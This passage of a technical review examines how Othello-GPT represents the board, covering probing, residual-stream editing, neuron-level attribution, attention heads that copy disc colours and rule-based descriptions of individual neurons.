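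A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. Average errors per case fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data reached such a board, so the model can't have memorised what to play there and had to apply its usual way of finding legal moves.

Li and colleagues also edited each square of a board in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's preferred move dropped. For the model trained on random games, the large drops came almost entirely from editing squares that made the move legal.

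The choice of layers mattered a good deal. Edits that start too early change a stream that doesn't yet represent the board reliably, while edits that start too late leave too few layers to work out new legal moves. A single edit may also be undone. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 in the stream, and the next layer flipped it back. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the change persisted. They attribute the reversal to later layers taking in information from the streams of earlier moves, which still describe the old board.

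An appendix to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing one layer still has a positive effect in Li and colleagues' data, and that editing several works better. It compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers build up the board and several layers use it. On that view, the board may be readable from a single layer even though editing that layer alone isn't enough to control it.

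### Editing the board by adding a vector

Nanda was wary of editing the residual stream with gradient descent because it is powerful enough that it can reach a state that gives the desired probe output but that the model would never produce. If a square's state lies along a direction, a much simpler edit should work.

Say that *v* is a vector of length 1 pointing from "theirs" towards "mine" for D4, and that the stream's value along it is $v \cdot x = -3$, so the disc is theirs. (The numbers are made up.) Adding 6*v* to the stream gives

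$$v \cdot (x + 6v) = -3 + 6 = +3,$$

and the disc is now mine. The value along any other direction *u* changes by $6\,(u \cdot v)$, which is zero if *u* and *v* are at right angles. So the edit leaves other squares alone as far as their directions don't overlap with that of D4.

Nanda first tried this with a single edit after layer 4. He reversed the sign of the residual stream's component along one square's direction, and the predictions changed as expected in the cases he examined. He called this the weakest part of his investigation because the edit needed some tuning and did not always work, and he had no systematic benchmark.

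Nanda and colleagues added the vector at every layer and used the same kind of test as Li and colleagues, with 1,000 cases. They also tried erasing discs by pushing the residual stream in the "empty" direction.

| Average errors per case | Flipping a disc | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

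Adding a vector to the residual stream once per layer works as well as repeated gradient steps, and better for erasing pieces. This is stronger evidence than probe accuracy that square states are encoded as directions. A probe might detect something that is only correlated with a square's state, but moving the stream along such a correlate would probably not change which moves the model predicts as legal so cleanly.

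They also had to intervene at several layers, and offered two possible reasons. Information from earlier layers may remain in the stream, where later layers can still read it. Or the model may repair itself after an intervention, as other researchers have observed in language models.

The residual stream also has directions for whether the last move flipped a disc. Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to detect these flips, and its F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.97 over the first six layers. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one flipped disc should make the model treat that disc as though it had never been flipped. Measured against the board with that disc unflipped, the model's errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49 after the edit. The edit works less well than changing the square's state directly, but it clearly affects the model's moves.

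### Smaller models and late positions

Hazineh and colleagues trained models with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered much of the board from one-layer models, and the probes' accuracy after the first layer was about the same in models with one, four and eight layers.

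Hazineh and colleagues tested whether the models used this information. They took a position with two possible next moves and ran the model on the second. They edited the stream at a single layer so that it represented the board after the first move, and checked whether the predictions shifted towards those for the first move. In the eight-layer model, this worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes performed close to their best there. The edit didn't work in the one-layer models, but a four-layer model with one head behaved much like the eight-layer model.

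They conclude that the shallow models encode the board without using it. That may be right, but the edit may also have failed because of where it was made. If it comes after a model's only layer, no later layer can use the new board, and all that remains is the final table of weights that turns the stream into move scores. The same is true of an edit after the last layer of the large model. The experiment does show that a probe can succeed at a point where an edit has no effect.

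Late in the game, the link between the board and the predictions also weakens in the full model. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the legal moves ranked highest. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes ranked highest at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that made the legal moves legal.

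One possible reason is that late positions allow shortcuts, because few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. But the model still uses the board, since adding vectors in positions after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms operate in parallel, or that early layers make rough predictions that later layers refine using the board.

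The probes' accuracy also drops late in the game, which per-square averages make easy to overlook. If a probe is right on 99.6% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets the entire board right in only 0.996⁶⁴, or 77%, of positions. The true share is probably higher, because errors probably cluster in difficult positions. Still, 99.6% accuracy per square doesn't mean that the model nearly always has a complete and correct board, or that it will make the same predictions when different move orders lead to the same board.

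### How much of the board comes free with the moves

Some of the board is easy to guess without working out any flips. Garg measured how much one can guess this way, using three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves.

Predicting a square's state from only the square and the move number gives 62% accuracy. (Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% by a similar method, choosing each square's most common state at each point in the game.) Adding some details about the last few moves raises this to 66%. The richest summary also includes whether anyone has played on the square, which player did and how long ago. This is the board as it would look if discs never flipped, and it gives 80% with black/white labels and 81% with mine/theirs labels.

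Garg calls this the floor. The moves determine the board completely, so the highest possible accuracy is 100%, and the useful measure is how much of the gap between the two the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black/white, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
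| Mine/theirs, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a board without flips, which fits the coin-toss calculation above. The linear mine/theirs probe recovers nearly everything the flips add. Garg also gave a linear probe both the summary of the moves and the residual stream. The stream added nothing beyond the summary with black/white labels, but it added 18 percentage points with mine/theirs labels.

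The middle row probably understates Li and colleagues' result. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues had, and describes the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. At Li and colleagues' published accuracy of 98.3%, the nonlinear probe would cover about 91% of the gap. A summary that guessed some of the flips would raise the floor and lower every value of *U*, but it would have to be very good to explain away 99%.

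*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) responds to the weaknesses of probing by comparing different models' internal representations instead. It retrains seven types of language model, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, on Othello moves and tests whether their representations share the board's layout up to isomorphism, meaning the same structure under a suitable mapping. The paper presents this as more direct evidence for an internal board. Agreement between different models would make it less likely that the board is a quirk of one network or one probe. But this comparison can't show whether any single neuron matters, because it is designed to ignore the coordinates each model uses to store information.

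### Is there a second copy?

Successful edits show that the model uses the directions the probes found, but it might also store the same information elsewhere in the stream. Singh and colleagues tested for this after layer 5, where their linear probes were 99.4% accurate.

A probe for one square has three weight vectors, one for each state, but the softmax depends only on the differences between the three scores, so two difference vectors contain everything the probe uses. Singh and colleagues removed the part of the stream in the plane spanned by these two vectors, leaving the other 510 dimensions. They trained a new probe on what was left, which was 33% accurate. They describe this as no better than random and conclude that the representation of the board is unique.

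The 33% accuracy is hard to interpret because it matches picking one of the three states at random, and a trained probe should do better. Always answering "empty" is right about 47% of the time, and guessing from the move number alone is right 62% of the time. Always choosing the most common of three states scores at least 33%, since that state must account for at least a third of the cases.

A score of exactly a third could come from averaging the separate accuracies for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", since a probe that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one and 0% on the other two. Singh and colleagues don't explain how they computed the figure. Even with this kind of average, a retrained probe should have beaten a third if any clue was left in the stream. Such clues include the number of moves played and the "flipped" direction, because a disc that has just flipped is always "theirs".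 The removed plane is unlikely to contain all of them.

Another possibility is that the new probes didn't train properly. Nanda and colleagues report similarly low accuracies, between 34% and 37%, for linear probes on a random network, while Li and colleagues' linear probes on a random network were right more than 70% of the time. How the researchers trained or scored the probes may explain both low results.

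If the retrained probes trained properly, the test is good evidence against a second linear copy nearly as accurate as the first, because a fall from 99.4% to 33% is too large for the scoring method alone to explain. The test does not rule out nonlinear copies, copies in other layers, or copies in the streams at earlier moves, which later layers can read through attention.

### What directions imply about neurons

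It is tempting to treat all this as a refutation of the single-neuron hypothesis, since the probes' directions are spread over many coordinates of the stream. But that is true of almost any direction in the stream, however the MLP neurons work. (The terms are easy to mix up. Hazineh and colleagues write that Othello-GPT's "neurons" encode the board linearly, but their probes read the 512 numbers of the stream.)

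Probing for a direction, adding or subtracting it, and removing it can give the same results whether one neuron or many write to it. Suppose that one neuron in layer 3 were active exactly when D4 is theirs, and that no other part of the network supplied this information. Whenever it was active, the neuron would add a multiple of its output vector to the stream. A linear probe on the later stream would find that direction and detect the state perfectly. Adding or subtracting the vector would change which moves the model predicts as legal, and a new probe could not detect the state once the vector was removed. All three results could also occur if 500 neurons each added a little along the same direction.

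Nanda and colleagues compared what the attention heads in layer 0 write for each played move with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. After these heads, and before any MLP neuron had acted, their probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The model therefore doesn't need a dedicated neuron to compute whether a square is empty, though some neurons may well respond to empty squares.

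The evidence on the colour of discs is weaker. When a layer turns an edited disc back to its old state, some part of that layer must be writing the state again. This counts against a single neuron that writes a square's state once for later layers to use, but the new contribution could come from attention heads or from another neuron that does the same job one layer later. The gradual rise in accuracy from layer to layer is also inconclusive, because it is an average over 64 squares, and each square could have its own neuron at a different depth.

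Two of the tests described earlier would address the question more directly: probes limited to *k* MLP neurons, and the participation ratio of a probe trained on all 2,048 neurons in a layer. The probing experiments in this section used neither. Li and colleagues varied the size of their nonlinear probe, but the added units were part of the probe, not of Othello-GPT. They also plotted the probes' weight vectors and found a pattern resembling the board's grid, which concerns how the squares' directions relate to each other, not how many neurons produce them.

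The results are therefore strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on dedicated neurons for the 60 "empty" states. For the 128 states that specify whose disc is on a square, the results show that later layers can read the state from a direction in the residual stream, but they don't show whether one neuron or several hundred put it there.

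## Neurons that write square states into the residual stream

A linear probe finds the direction that carries a square's state, but it doesn't identify the parts of the network that wrote the state there. We can find those parts with simple arithmetic because the residual stream is a sum. Nanda and colleagues point out that any linear reading of the stream therefore splits into separate contributions from the embeddings, attention heads and neurons.

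### Splitting a reading into contributions

Let *v* be the direction for "C4 is mine" and *x* the stream after some layer. Leaving out constant terms, the reading is

$$v \cdot x = v \cdot x^0 + \sum_h v \cdot \text{Att}_h + \sum_i a_i\,(w_i^{\text{out}} \cdot v),$$

where $x^0$ is the stream before layer 0 and the sums cover every head and neuron up to that layer. Neuron *i* therefore contributes

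$$c_i = a_i\,(w_i^{\text{out}} \cdot v).$$

The second factor is the neuron's effect on the reading per unit of activation, which is fixed once the model is trained. If it is −0.5 and the activation is 2, the neuron changes the reading by −1, towards "theirs". We can therefore tell which squares a neuron can affect from the weights alone, but we need its activations to tell when it affects them.

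Replacing *v* with the input weights of a later neuron makes the same product measure how strongly the earlier neuron contributes to activating the later one, after allowing for the rescaling step between them. Researchers can use this to trace a computation backwards from a square's state to the moves that caused it.

Attribution counts only direct contributions. A neuron in layer 0 that affects C4 only by activating a neuron in layer 1 gets no credit for C4. Later layers may also cancel a large contribution, so ablation is still necessary to show that a neuron matters to the output.

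It also helps to distinguish what activates a neuron from what it writes. Singh and colleagues looked for neurons that are active when the disc on square G2 has just flipped. Of the four best detectors by F1, two write "G2 is theirs", as one might expect, since a disc that has just flipped is always "theirs". The other two have different functions related to G2.

### Empty and occupied squares

Whether a square is empty is the easiest state to trace, because it depends only on which moves the players have made. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note linked from Lin and colleagues' post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, follows the square B3 through a game in which a player plays there on move 30. After layer 0, the residual stream's value along the "B3 is empty" direction is large before move 30 and small from then on. The model uses one mechanism at move 30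 and another at later moves.

At move 30, the embedding of the token B3 aligns with the input weights of MLP neuron 1442 in layer 0 and activates it, with almost no contribution from attention. The neuron's output then pushes the residual stream away from the "B3 is empty" direction. In a test set of 50 games, neuron 1442 was active exactly when the last move was B3.

All 60 playable squares seem to have a "move detector" of this kind, such as neuron 1198 for B5 and neuron 260 for A4. In the game used to find them, each detector contributed over 100 times as much to its square's "empty" direction as the average neuron in the layer. The same neurons matched the same squares in 20 games checked by hand.

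These neurons detect an event rather than a state, so they don't fit the single-neuron hypothesis even though there is one per square. Neuron 1442 is off again at move 31, although B3 stays occupied for the rest of the game. If the model receives all 59 moves, B3 is occupied at 30 positions and the neuron is on at only one of them. As a detector of "B3 is occupied", it has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/30 and an F1 of about 0.06.

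From move 31 on, attention heads supply the information. Head 2 of layer 0 attends mainly to the previous move, and head 3 to the move before that. Each copies into the current stream the fact that a player has taken the square. At move 31, most of head 2's contribution to the "B3 is empty" direction comes from the stream at move 30. Other heads in the layer attend to all the earlier moves of one player. The note conjectures that these heads do the same for older moves but does not check this.

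Nanda and colleagues had already found a similar split between heads with a different method. They took 4,569 partial games that included the move A4 and replaced that move with another, keeping the games legal. They then measured how much each head in layer 0 changed the reading of whether A4 was empty. Different heads mattered depending on which player had played A4. Heads 3 and 6 (counting from 0) follow one player's moves, and heads 0, 2 and 7 follow the other's.

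It is unclear why the model needs move detectors, because the token's embedding already identifies the square and could itself point away from the "empty" direction. The note suggests that the model stores the fact that the square is occupied redundantly because it has spare capacity. But at least one detector also helps determine the colours of other discs.

### Neuron 421 and the move A4

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another working note behind the post, begins with the sixth move of a test game. After layer 0, the probe gives "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability for C4. After layer 1, it correctly reads "theirs". The MLP neurons in layer 1 are responsible for this change. Along the "C4 is mine" direction, the MLP block contributes −0.77, compared with −0.07 from the stream entering the layer and +0.19 from the layer's attention heads.

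Neuron 421 of layer 1 (L1N421) accounts for about 37% of it. When this neuron is active, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" at the same time. Two other neurons, 1845 and 865, together account for about another 30%. They are also rarely active and push several squares in this column towards "theirs".

The letters stand for rows here, so A4 is on the top edge of the board and B4, C4 and D4 lie directly below it. When a player has just taken A4, the new disc and any discs it flipped are "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move. If the move captured discs down the column, these include discs on the squares directly below A4.

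Neuron 421 seems to push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. (D4 is a centre square, so it is always occupied.) The neuron's behaviour matched this rule in all 50 test games. The table shows where the neuron's input came from in two of those games, before its constant is added.

| Contribution to the input of neuron 421 | B4 occupied | B4 empty |
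|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Attention, layer 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| MLP, layer 0 | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Attention, layer 1 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

When B4 is occupied, most of the layer-0 MLP's contribution comes from neuron 260, the move detector for A4. The embeddings and the MLP together supply about 60% of neuron 421's input, so the signal that the last move was A4 explains about 0.37 × 0.60 = 22% of the change in C4. The rest of the input comes mainly from the layer-0 attention heads, whose contribution is not explained in the case study.

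Neuron 377 of layer 0 is active when the last move is A4 and nobody has yet played B4. It lowers neuron 421's input by more than neuron 260 raises it, so neuron 421 stays off. If a player has already taken B4, heads 1, 4 and 5 of layer 0 bring a strong negative signal from that earlier move to the current stream. This keeps neuron 377 off, so neuron 421 can switch on.

Neuron 377 was active in exactly the five test games in which A4 came before B4. But it may not be the whole explanation, because the direct contribution of the layer-0 attention heads also fell between the two games in the table, by 1.30 compared with 1.70 for the MLP. Neuron 421 also stayed off in a sixth game, where C4 was the empty square, but the case study doesn't trace how.

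Neuron 421 is sometimes wrong because its rule checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied, but not whose discs are on them. A player can take A4 by capturing along the top row or a diagonal, leaving the opponent's discs in the column below. This happened in seven of the 50 games, and the neuron wrongly pushed B4 and C4 towards "theirs". It was active in 44 games and right about both squares in 37 of them, or 84%.

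A rule that ignores colour makes sense this early in the network. After the first attention block, the residual stream already shows which squares are occupied, but the colours of many discs are still uncertain. Neuron 421 can reasonably approximate the exact rule before the model has the information to apply it.

Later layers correct all nine squares that neuron 421 pushed the wrong way in the seven games. One read "mine" with more than 80% probability after layer 1, five more after layer 3 and the last three after layer 4. Two of the nine already read "theirs" after layer 0, before neuron 421 had acted, so it wasn't the only source of error. The case study doesn't include a test with the neuron switched off, so it doesn't show how much sooner the correct readings would have appeared without it.

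### Attention heads that copy colours from earlier moves

The A4 rule changes squares after one particular move. The current residual stream must also represent the colour of a disc that hasn't changed for ten moves, and *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) suggests that attention heads are largely responsible for this.

Most of the model's heads attend either to moves an even number of steps back or to moves an odd number of steps back. Maar calls them mine-heads and yours-heads. They give less weight to older moves, and their attention patterns hardly vary from game to game.

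The labels "mine" and "theirs" are relative to the player about to move, so a disc that hasn't flipped still changes label after every move. A head that copies a disc's colour from an odd number of moves back must therefore read "mine" and write "theirs", or the reverse. When Maar compared what the heads read and write, the results largely matched this.

He calls the mechanism the previous colour circuit. It works roughly like a weighted average of the colours a disc had at earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. The extra weight on flips helps because a disc keeps the colour it got when it last flipped.

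In Maar's example, the square is D3, which is D4 in official notation because he counts columns from 0. At position 19 of a game, the latest move has flipped the disc on this square, so it is "theirs". The stream entering layer 1 already encoded "theirs", but the model had given the disc the same colour at position 18, before the flip, when that was wrong. The disc's previous flip was at position 16, where the stream encoded it after layer 0. The attention heads of layer 1 gave position 16 the most weight and changed the encoded state to "mine", which was correct just before the latest move. An MLP neuron in the same layer then added the new flip and changed the state back to "theirs".

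Maar tested the circuit on 64,000 games. He kept only the average of the attention layers' input and the parts along the "mine", "theirs" and "flipped" directions. He then compared the colours that the probes read from the attention output with those from the unaltered model. The colours matched on 81.8% of occupied squares overall, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, position and square. Keeping only the "flipped" direction gave 76.8% agreement.

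The circuit agrees with the real attention output in 81.8% of cases. Guessing between two colours would give about 50%, so the circuit captures much of what the heads do, though Maar describes it as a rough approximation. The 81.8% doesn't measure how often the circuit is right about the board, because the attention output is itself sometimes wrong.

If heads carry colours forward in this way, they could also help the model correct neuron 421's errors. The residual stream at earlier moves may still encode C4's correct owner, and the heads could copy that information to the current move. However, nobody has traced a correction of the A4 rule to a particular head.

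### A proposed circuit for flipping discs

If the model copied the old colours, it would only have to add the new disc and flip the captured ones at each move. Maar expected MLP neurons to do the flipping because he had found some that appeared to do this. Neuron 1411 of layer 1 did the flipping in the D3 example. Its input weights suggest that it responds when a player plays H7, G6 or F5 and captures along the diagonal as far as C2, where that player already has a disc. D3 is next to C2 on this diagonal, so all three captures flip it.

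Maar calls such neurons monosemantic, a term that usually means that a neuron has a single meaning. He uses it for neurons that are active when specific discs need to flip. To find them systematically, he defined each flipping rule by three things:

- the square of the disc at the far end of the captured line, which must be "theirs"
- the direction of the line
- the number of discs to flip, from one to six

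Using 10,000 games, he compared each neuron's average activation when a rule applied with its average when the rule did not. If the difference was above 0.17, he counted the neuron as following the rule. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a difference above that threshold suggests the neuron's activation is positive when the rule applies.

Maar reports how many neurons matched each rule but gives no total for monosemantic neurons. Most rules had no matching neurons or only a handful, while some had a great many, especially in later layers. Adding these counts wouldn't give that total, because one neuron can match several rules. The threshold is also lenient enough that a neuron weakly active in many unrelated situations could pass, so a match doesn't show that the neuron has only one meaning.

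He then tested whether the matching neurons were enough to flip the right discs. At each move, he worked out which rules applied, kept the neurons that matched them, and replaced the rest of the layer's neurons with their average activations. If the matching neurons were enough, the probes should still have found the same newly flipped discs as in the unaltered model. In most layers, the probes did no better than when he replaced all the neurons. They did better only in later layers, where so many neurons matched the rules that much of the layer remained intact.

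The procedure had worked for neuron 1411, but Maar says he should have checked more randomly chosen rules before running the full experiment. He also says his code may contain a bug. He considers the result mild evidence against the claim that individual neurons implement interpretable rules, but notes that he tested only one specific set of rules.

A less drastic explanation is that a square's update can fail when most of the neurons contributing to it are missing, even if every one of them follows a simple rule. Neuron 421 has a readable rule, but it doesn't fit Maar's definition because it depends on which squares are occupied, not on whose discs they hold. Even if his method had kept this neuron, more than half of the push on C4 in the example came from other neurons. The experiment is still evidence against a design in which a few neurons with exact flipping rules are enough for each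 move.

### The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis

Lin and colleagues propose in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the model works out the board by combining many local rules like the one for A4. Each rule is often right but sometimes wrong, and together they produce the correct board. The alternative would be a short general procedure, such as one that finds captured discs the same way everywhere on the board.

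Their main evidence beyond the A4 rule is how probe readings change from layer to layer. They applied a linear probe to the residual stream after every layer, for many moves and games, and found that the reading for a square often rises and falls before it settles. We would expect this if the model were adding up rules that sometimes conflict. If it determined each square once, the reading would more likely change in a single step.

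The pattern could have other causes. Lin and colleagues used a probe trained on layer 6 to read earlier layers. If the direction for a square shifts somewhat between layers, the probe's reading could change even when the information stays the same. The A4 case is better evidence because it connects a temporary wrong reading to a particular neuron and to the condition that does not affect that neuron's activation.

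The hypothesis might also explain why the model sometimes ranks an illegal move highest, which a correct general algorithm would never do. All the relevant heuristics may fail at once in some rare positions. Lin and colleagues suggest testing this by examining the model's errors.

They call the bag of heuristics their best guess but say they can't rule out that the model also learned a single succinct algorithm. One detailed case and a general pattern across layers are not enough to exclude this. The A4 rule explains only 22% of the C4 change, so something else could account for the rest.

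A reader commenting under the post argues that the architecture makes a general algorithm difficult, because the model can never start from the finished board it computed for an earlier move. A component that only determines which discs flip would need its own earlier outputs as inputs, because whose discs are on the line now depends on which discs flipped before. A transformer can't feed those outputs back into the same layer, so it has to rely on unfinished boards, and one that is probably right is useful.

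Maar's measurements fit this account. In each layer, the probes read the colours very accurately up to some point in the game, and then accuracy begins to drop. Early positions involve fewer flips, so a few layers are enough to compute the colours correctly.

The commenter adds that rules specific to each part of the board may not be wasteful. A general capture rule would still have to run separately for every line within the same pass, which might be no more efficient than having a separate rule for each place. In reply, another reader agreed that Othello-GPT may be close to the best solution its architecture allows.

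Another comment questions whether "heuristics" and "algorithm" are real alternatives here. A circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps consists of simple logical operations, none of which looks like addition. Similarly, a program that checks every line in turn would look like unrelated checks if it ran them all at once. On this view, what matters is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

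Othello's symmetry offers a way to test this. The starting position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either long diagonal, and these move A4 to three other edge squares. If each of those squares has a neuron with the corresponding rule, and the same holds for most other rules, the list can be described much more briefly than its length suggests. If the rules differ from one edge to the next, "bag" is the better word. Either way, the board's updates would be spread over many neurons, because even a perfectly regular list needs a separate neuron for each copy of a rule.

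### Several squares per neuron, several neurons per square

Neuron 421 follows a rule that fits in one sentence, but it isn't dedicated to any one square. It is active at most once in a game, when a player takes A4, and it then updates three squares at once. At every other move, the state of C4 has to come from other parts of the model. Even when a player takes A4, other neurons supply most of the change.

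A neuron can therefore follow a readable rule without encoding a square's state on its own. The residual stream adds up the outputs of many neurons with narrow conditions and the colours that attention heads copy from earlier moves, and the direction for C4 carries the total. Singh and colleagues likewise describe layers 0 to 4 as building a distributed representation of the board. They find neurons with simple rules mostly in layers 5 and 6, and many of these detect patterns that make a move legal.

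An ablation test of the A4 rule would therefore have to switch off neurons 421, 1845 and 865 together and use only positions where a move at A4 has just captured pieces down the column.

Researchers do not yet know how many neurons typically contribute to updating a square. The 37% figure comes from a case study of one square at one move of one game, chosen because the reading changed sharply within a single layer. A sharp change is more likely when one neuron makes an unusually large contribution, so the top neuron's share is probably smaller in most cases.

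## Neurons that detect patterns of several squares

The best evidence for readable single neurons in Othello-GPT comes from the later layers. By about layer 4, the residual stream encodes most of the board, but the model still has to compute which moves are legal. Lin and colleagues use the term "board pattern" for a line of squares whose states make a move legal. They found hundreds of neurons that are active almost exactly when certain board patterns are present.

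### A neuron for one diagonal

Nanda found the first example while trying to explain a single prediction. He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version that differed only in the last move. C0, a square on the left edge (he counts columns from 0), was a legal next move in the original but not in the altered version. He then used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes.

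He first copied neurons from the altered game into the original, one at a time, and found that no single neuron was necessary for C0's high score. But when he copied them from the original game into the altered one, neuron 1393 of layer 5 restored 75% of the difference in C0's score by itself.

The effect was larger than what neuron 1393 adds directly to C0's score, so some of the 75% came from elsewhere in the network. In both games, a neuron in layer 7 strongly lowered that score before the patch, but lowered it much less afterward.

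To find out what activates neuron 1393, Nanda compared its input weights with the linear probe's directions. For each square he used two directions, one from "theirs" to "mine" and one from occupied to empty. The neuron's weights mostly matched three conditions: C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. The three squares are consecutive on a diagonal, so C0 is a legal move because a disc there captures the one on D1.

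The board directions explained 64% of the neuron's input weights. If this is a share of squared length, the figure for a random vector would be about 25%, because the directions span about a quarter of the stream's dimensions. The neuron's activations support the same reading, since D1 was always theirs and E2 always mine in the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where it activated most strongly.

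Nearly all of the neuron's high activations occurred when the diagonal was present, but the neuron was off in some positions that contained the diagonal. This high precision and lower recall suggest that the neuron depends on a further condition that Nanda didn't identify. The neuron also slightly raises the score of D1, which can't be a legal move while it holds a disc.

Output weights can be misleading too. Nanda looked at the layer-4 neurons whose activations varied most, and each one's output weights seemed to match the direction for "this square is empty" for one particular square. The weights matched the direction that raises the score of a move on that square even better, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. The match with emptiness alone would have looked like good evidence for the single-neuron hypothesis, but emptiness depends only on the moves played, so there is little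 reason for it to be computed so late in the model.

The probe was probably the cause. Nanda had trained it on activations after layer 6, where a square with a high move score is almost certainly empty, so its "empty" direction partly reflected the move score. The layer-4 neurons were more likely promoting moves than recording empty squares.

### Neurons that cover several patterns

Lin and colleagues looked for such neurons systematically by treating each MLP neuron as a yes/no detector and comparing it with the board patterns present in 60,000 positions. Neurons usually matched groups of patterns best. For example, a neuron might be on whenever G1 is legal along a certain row or a certain diagonal, and off otherwise.

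They counted only groups in which every pattern makes the same move legal, because otherwise a neuron that is on at every move would pass as a perfect detector of "some pattern is present". They found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99, about ten for each playable square.

Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns in total. In 76 of these, the empty square would be one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. The other 960 are the possible lines counted earlier. Single-move neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 with an F1 above 0.99 covered 75.2% of all patterns. Relaxing the criteria to include all neurons with an F1 above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%. If these are percentages of 1,036, the neurons covered about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can occur.

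Lin and colleagues then ablated the pattern neurons in games that contained the patterns each neuron detects. The effect was small but specific to the target move, whose probability changed by an average of −1.5% in layers 3 to 6, compared with +0.03% for each other square. These figures must be percentage points, because probabilities sum to one and a loss of 1.5 points shared among 59 other moves gives each about 0.03. A move with nine legal alternatives should have a probability of 10%, so ablating one of its pattern neurons would reduce that probability by about a seventh.

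In layer 7, ablation had the opposite effect and raised the target move's probability by an average of 15%. The pattern neurons there lower the score of the move whose patterns they detect. Lin and colleagues suggest that this helps the model give all legal moves the same probability.

Neurons that lower already high scores could stop moves that are legal along several lines from getting too much probability. If each pattern added 3 to a move's score, a move that is legal along two lines would be about 20 times as probable as a move that is legal along one, since $e^3 \approx 20$, although the correct prediction gives both the same probability. Nanda suspected that the layer-7 suppression he saw compensated for dropout during training, and both explanations could be right.

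Some neurons respond to the stage of the game instead of the board. For example, the activation of neuron 18 in layer 0 changes with the move number, largely regardless of which moves are played. Lin and colleagues call these clock neurons and found evidence that they respond to the part of the input that marks each move's place in the sequence. A model could use this information as a rough guide to legal moves, because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game and more often later, but Lin and colleagues didn't establish how the model uses these neurons.

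### From activations to rules

Interpreting neurons one at a time, as with neuron 1393, takes a lot of work. Singh and colleagues automated this by training a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the board. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Each path ends in a predicted activation, which is the neuron's average activation over the training positions that followed that path.

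The trees could use 320 facts, five for each of the 64 squares: whether the square was in each of three possible states, whether it was the most recent move, and whether the last move flipped its disc. Singh and colleagues trained the trees on 6,000 games and limited each path to four tests. They also required at least 50 training positions at the end of every path, so that no rule was based on only a handful of cases.

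One path might look like this for a neuron such as 1393. (The path and the activation are made up.)

1. Is D1 theirs? Yes.
2. Is E2 theirs? No.
3. Is E2 empty? No.
4. Is C0 empty? Yes. The predicted activation is 1.8.

Questions 2 and 3 together imply that E2 is mine. After this simplification, the path becomes the rule "C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". The tree may have another path with high activation, where D1 isn't theirs but C1 is theirs, C2 is mine and C0 is empty. The neuron's full description joins the two with an OR:

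$$(\text{C0 empty} \land \text{D1 theirs} \land \text{E2 mine}) \lor (\text{C0 empty} \land \text{D1 not theirs} \land \text{C1 theirs} \land \text{C2 mine})$$

To decide which paths count as high, Singh and colleagues used a standard method that splits values into two groups with as little variation as possible within each. They could then enter a pattern and list all neurons whose rules it satisfies.

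They graded the trees by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (a-\hat a)^2}{\sum (a-\bar a)^2}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's real activation, $\hat a$ is the tree's prediction and $\bar a$ is the neuron's average activation. An $R^2$ of 1 means the tree predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had an $R^2$ above 0.7.

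Linear models with few inputs did worse than the trees. A linear model adds up evidence from separate squares, so it can't easily require all the conditions at once. The trees' better performance is therefore some evidence that these neurons respond to combinations. The squares that stood out in the neurons' input weights also overlapped more with the squares in the trees' rules than with those from the alternative methods.

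A rule can predict a neuron's activation well without capturing what the rest of the network uses from that neuron. Singh and colleagues tested for this by replacing the well-described neurons in several layers with the outputs of their trees. The model still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activation, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

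This is good evidence that the rules preserve most of what matters about these neurons. It doesn't show that rules could replace the whole network, because the researchers kept all the lower-scoring neurons and excluded layer 7 from the replacement. The trees also received the true board as input, while an ordinary layer-5 neuron receives only the board computed by earlier layers, which is sometimes wrong, so the replacements may have had an advantage.

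### Removing the neurons for one line

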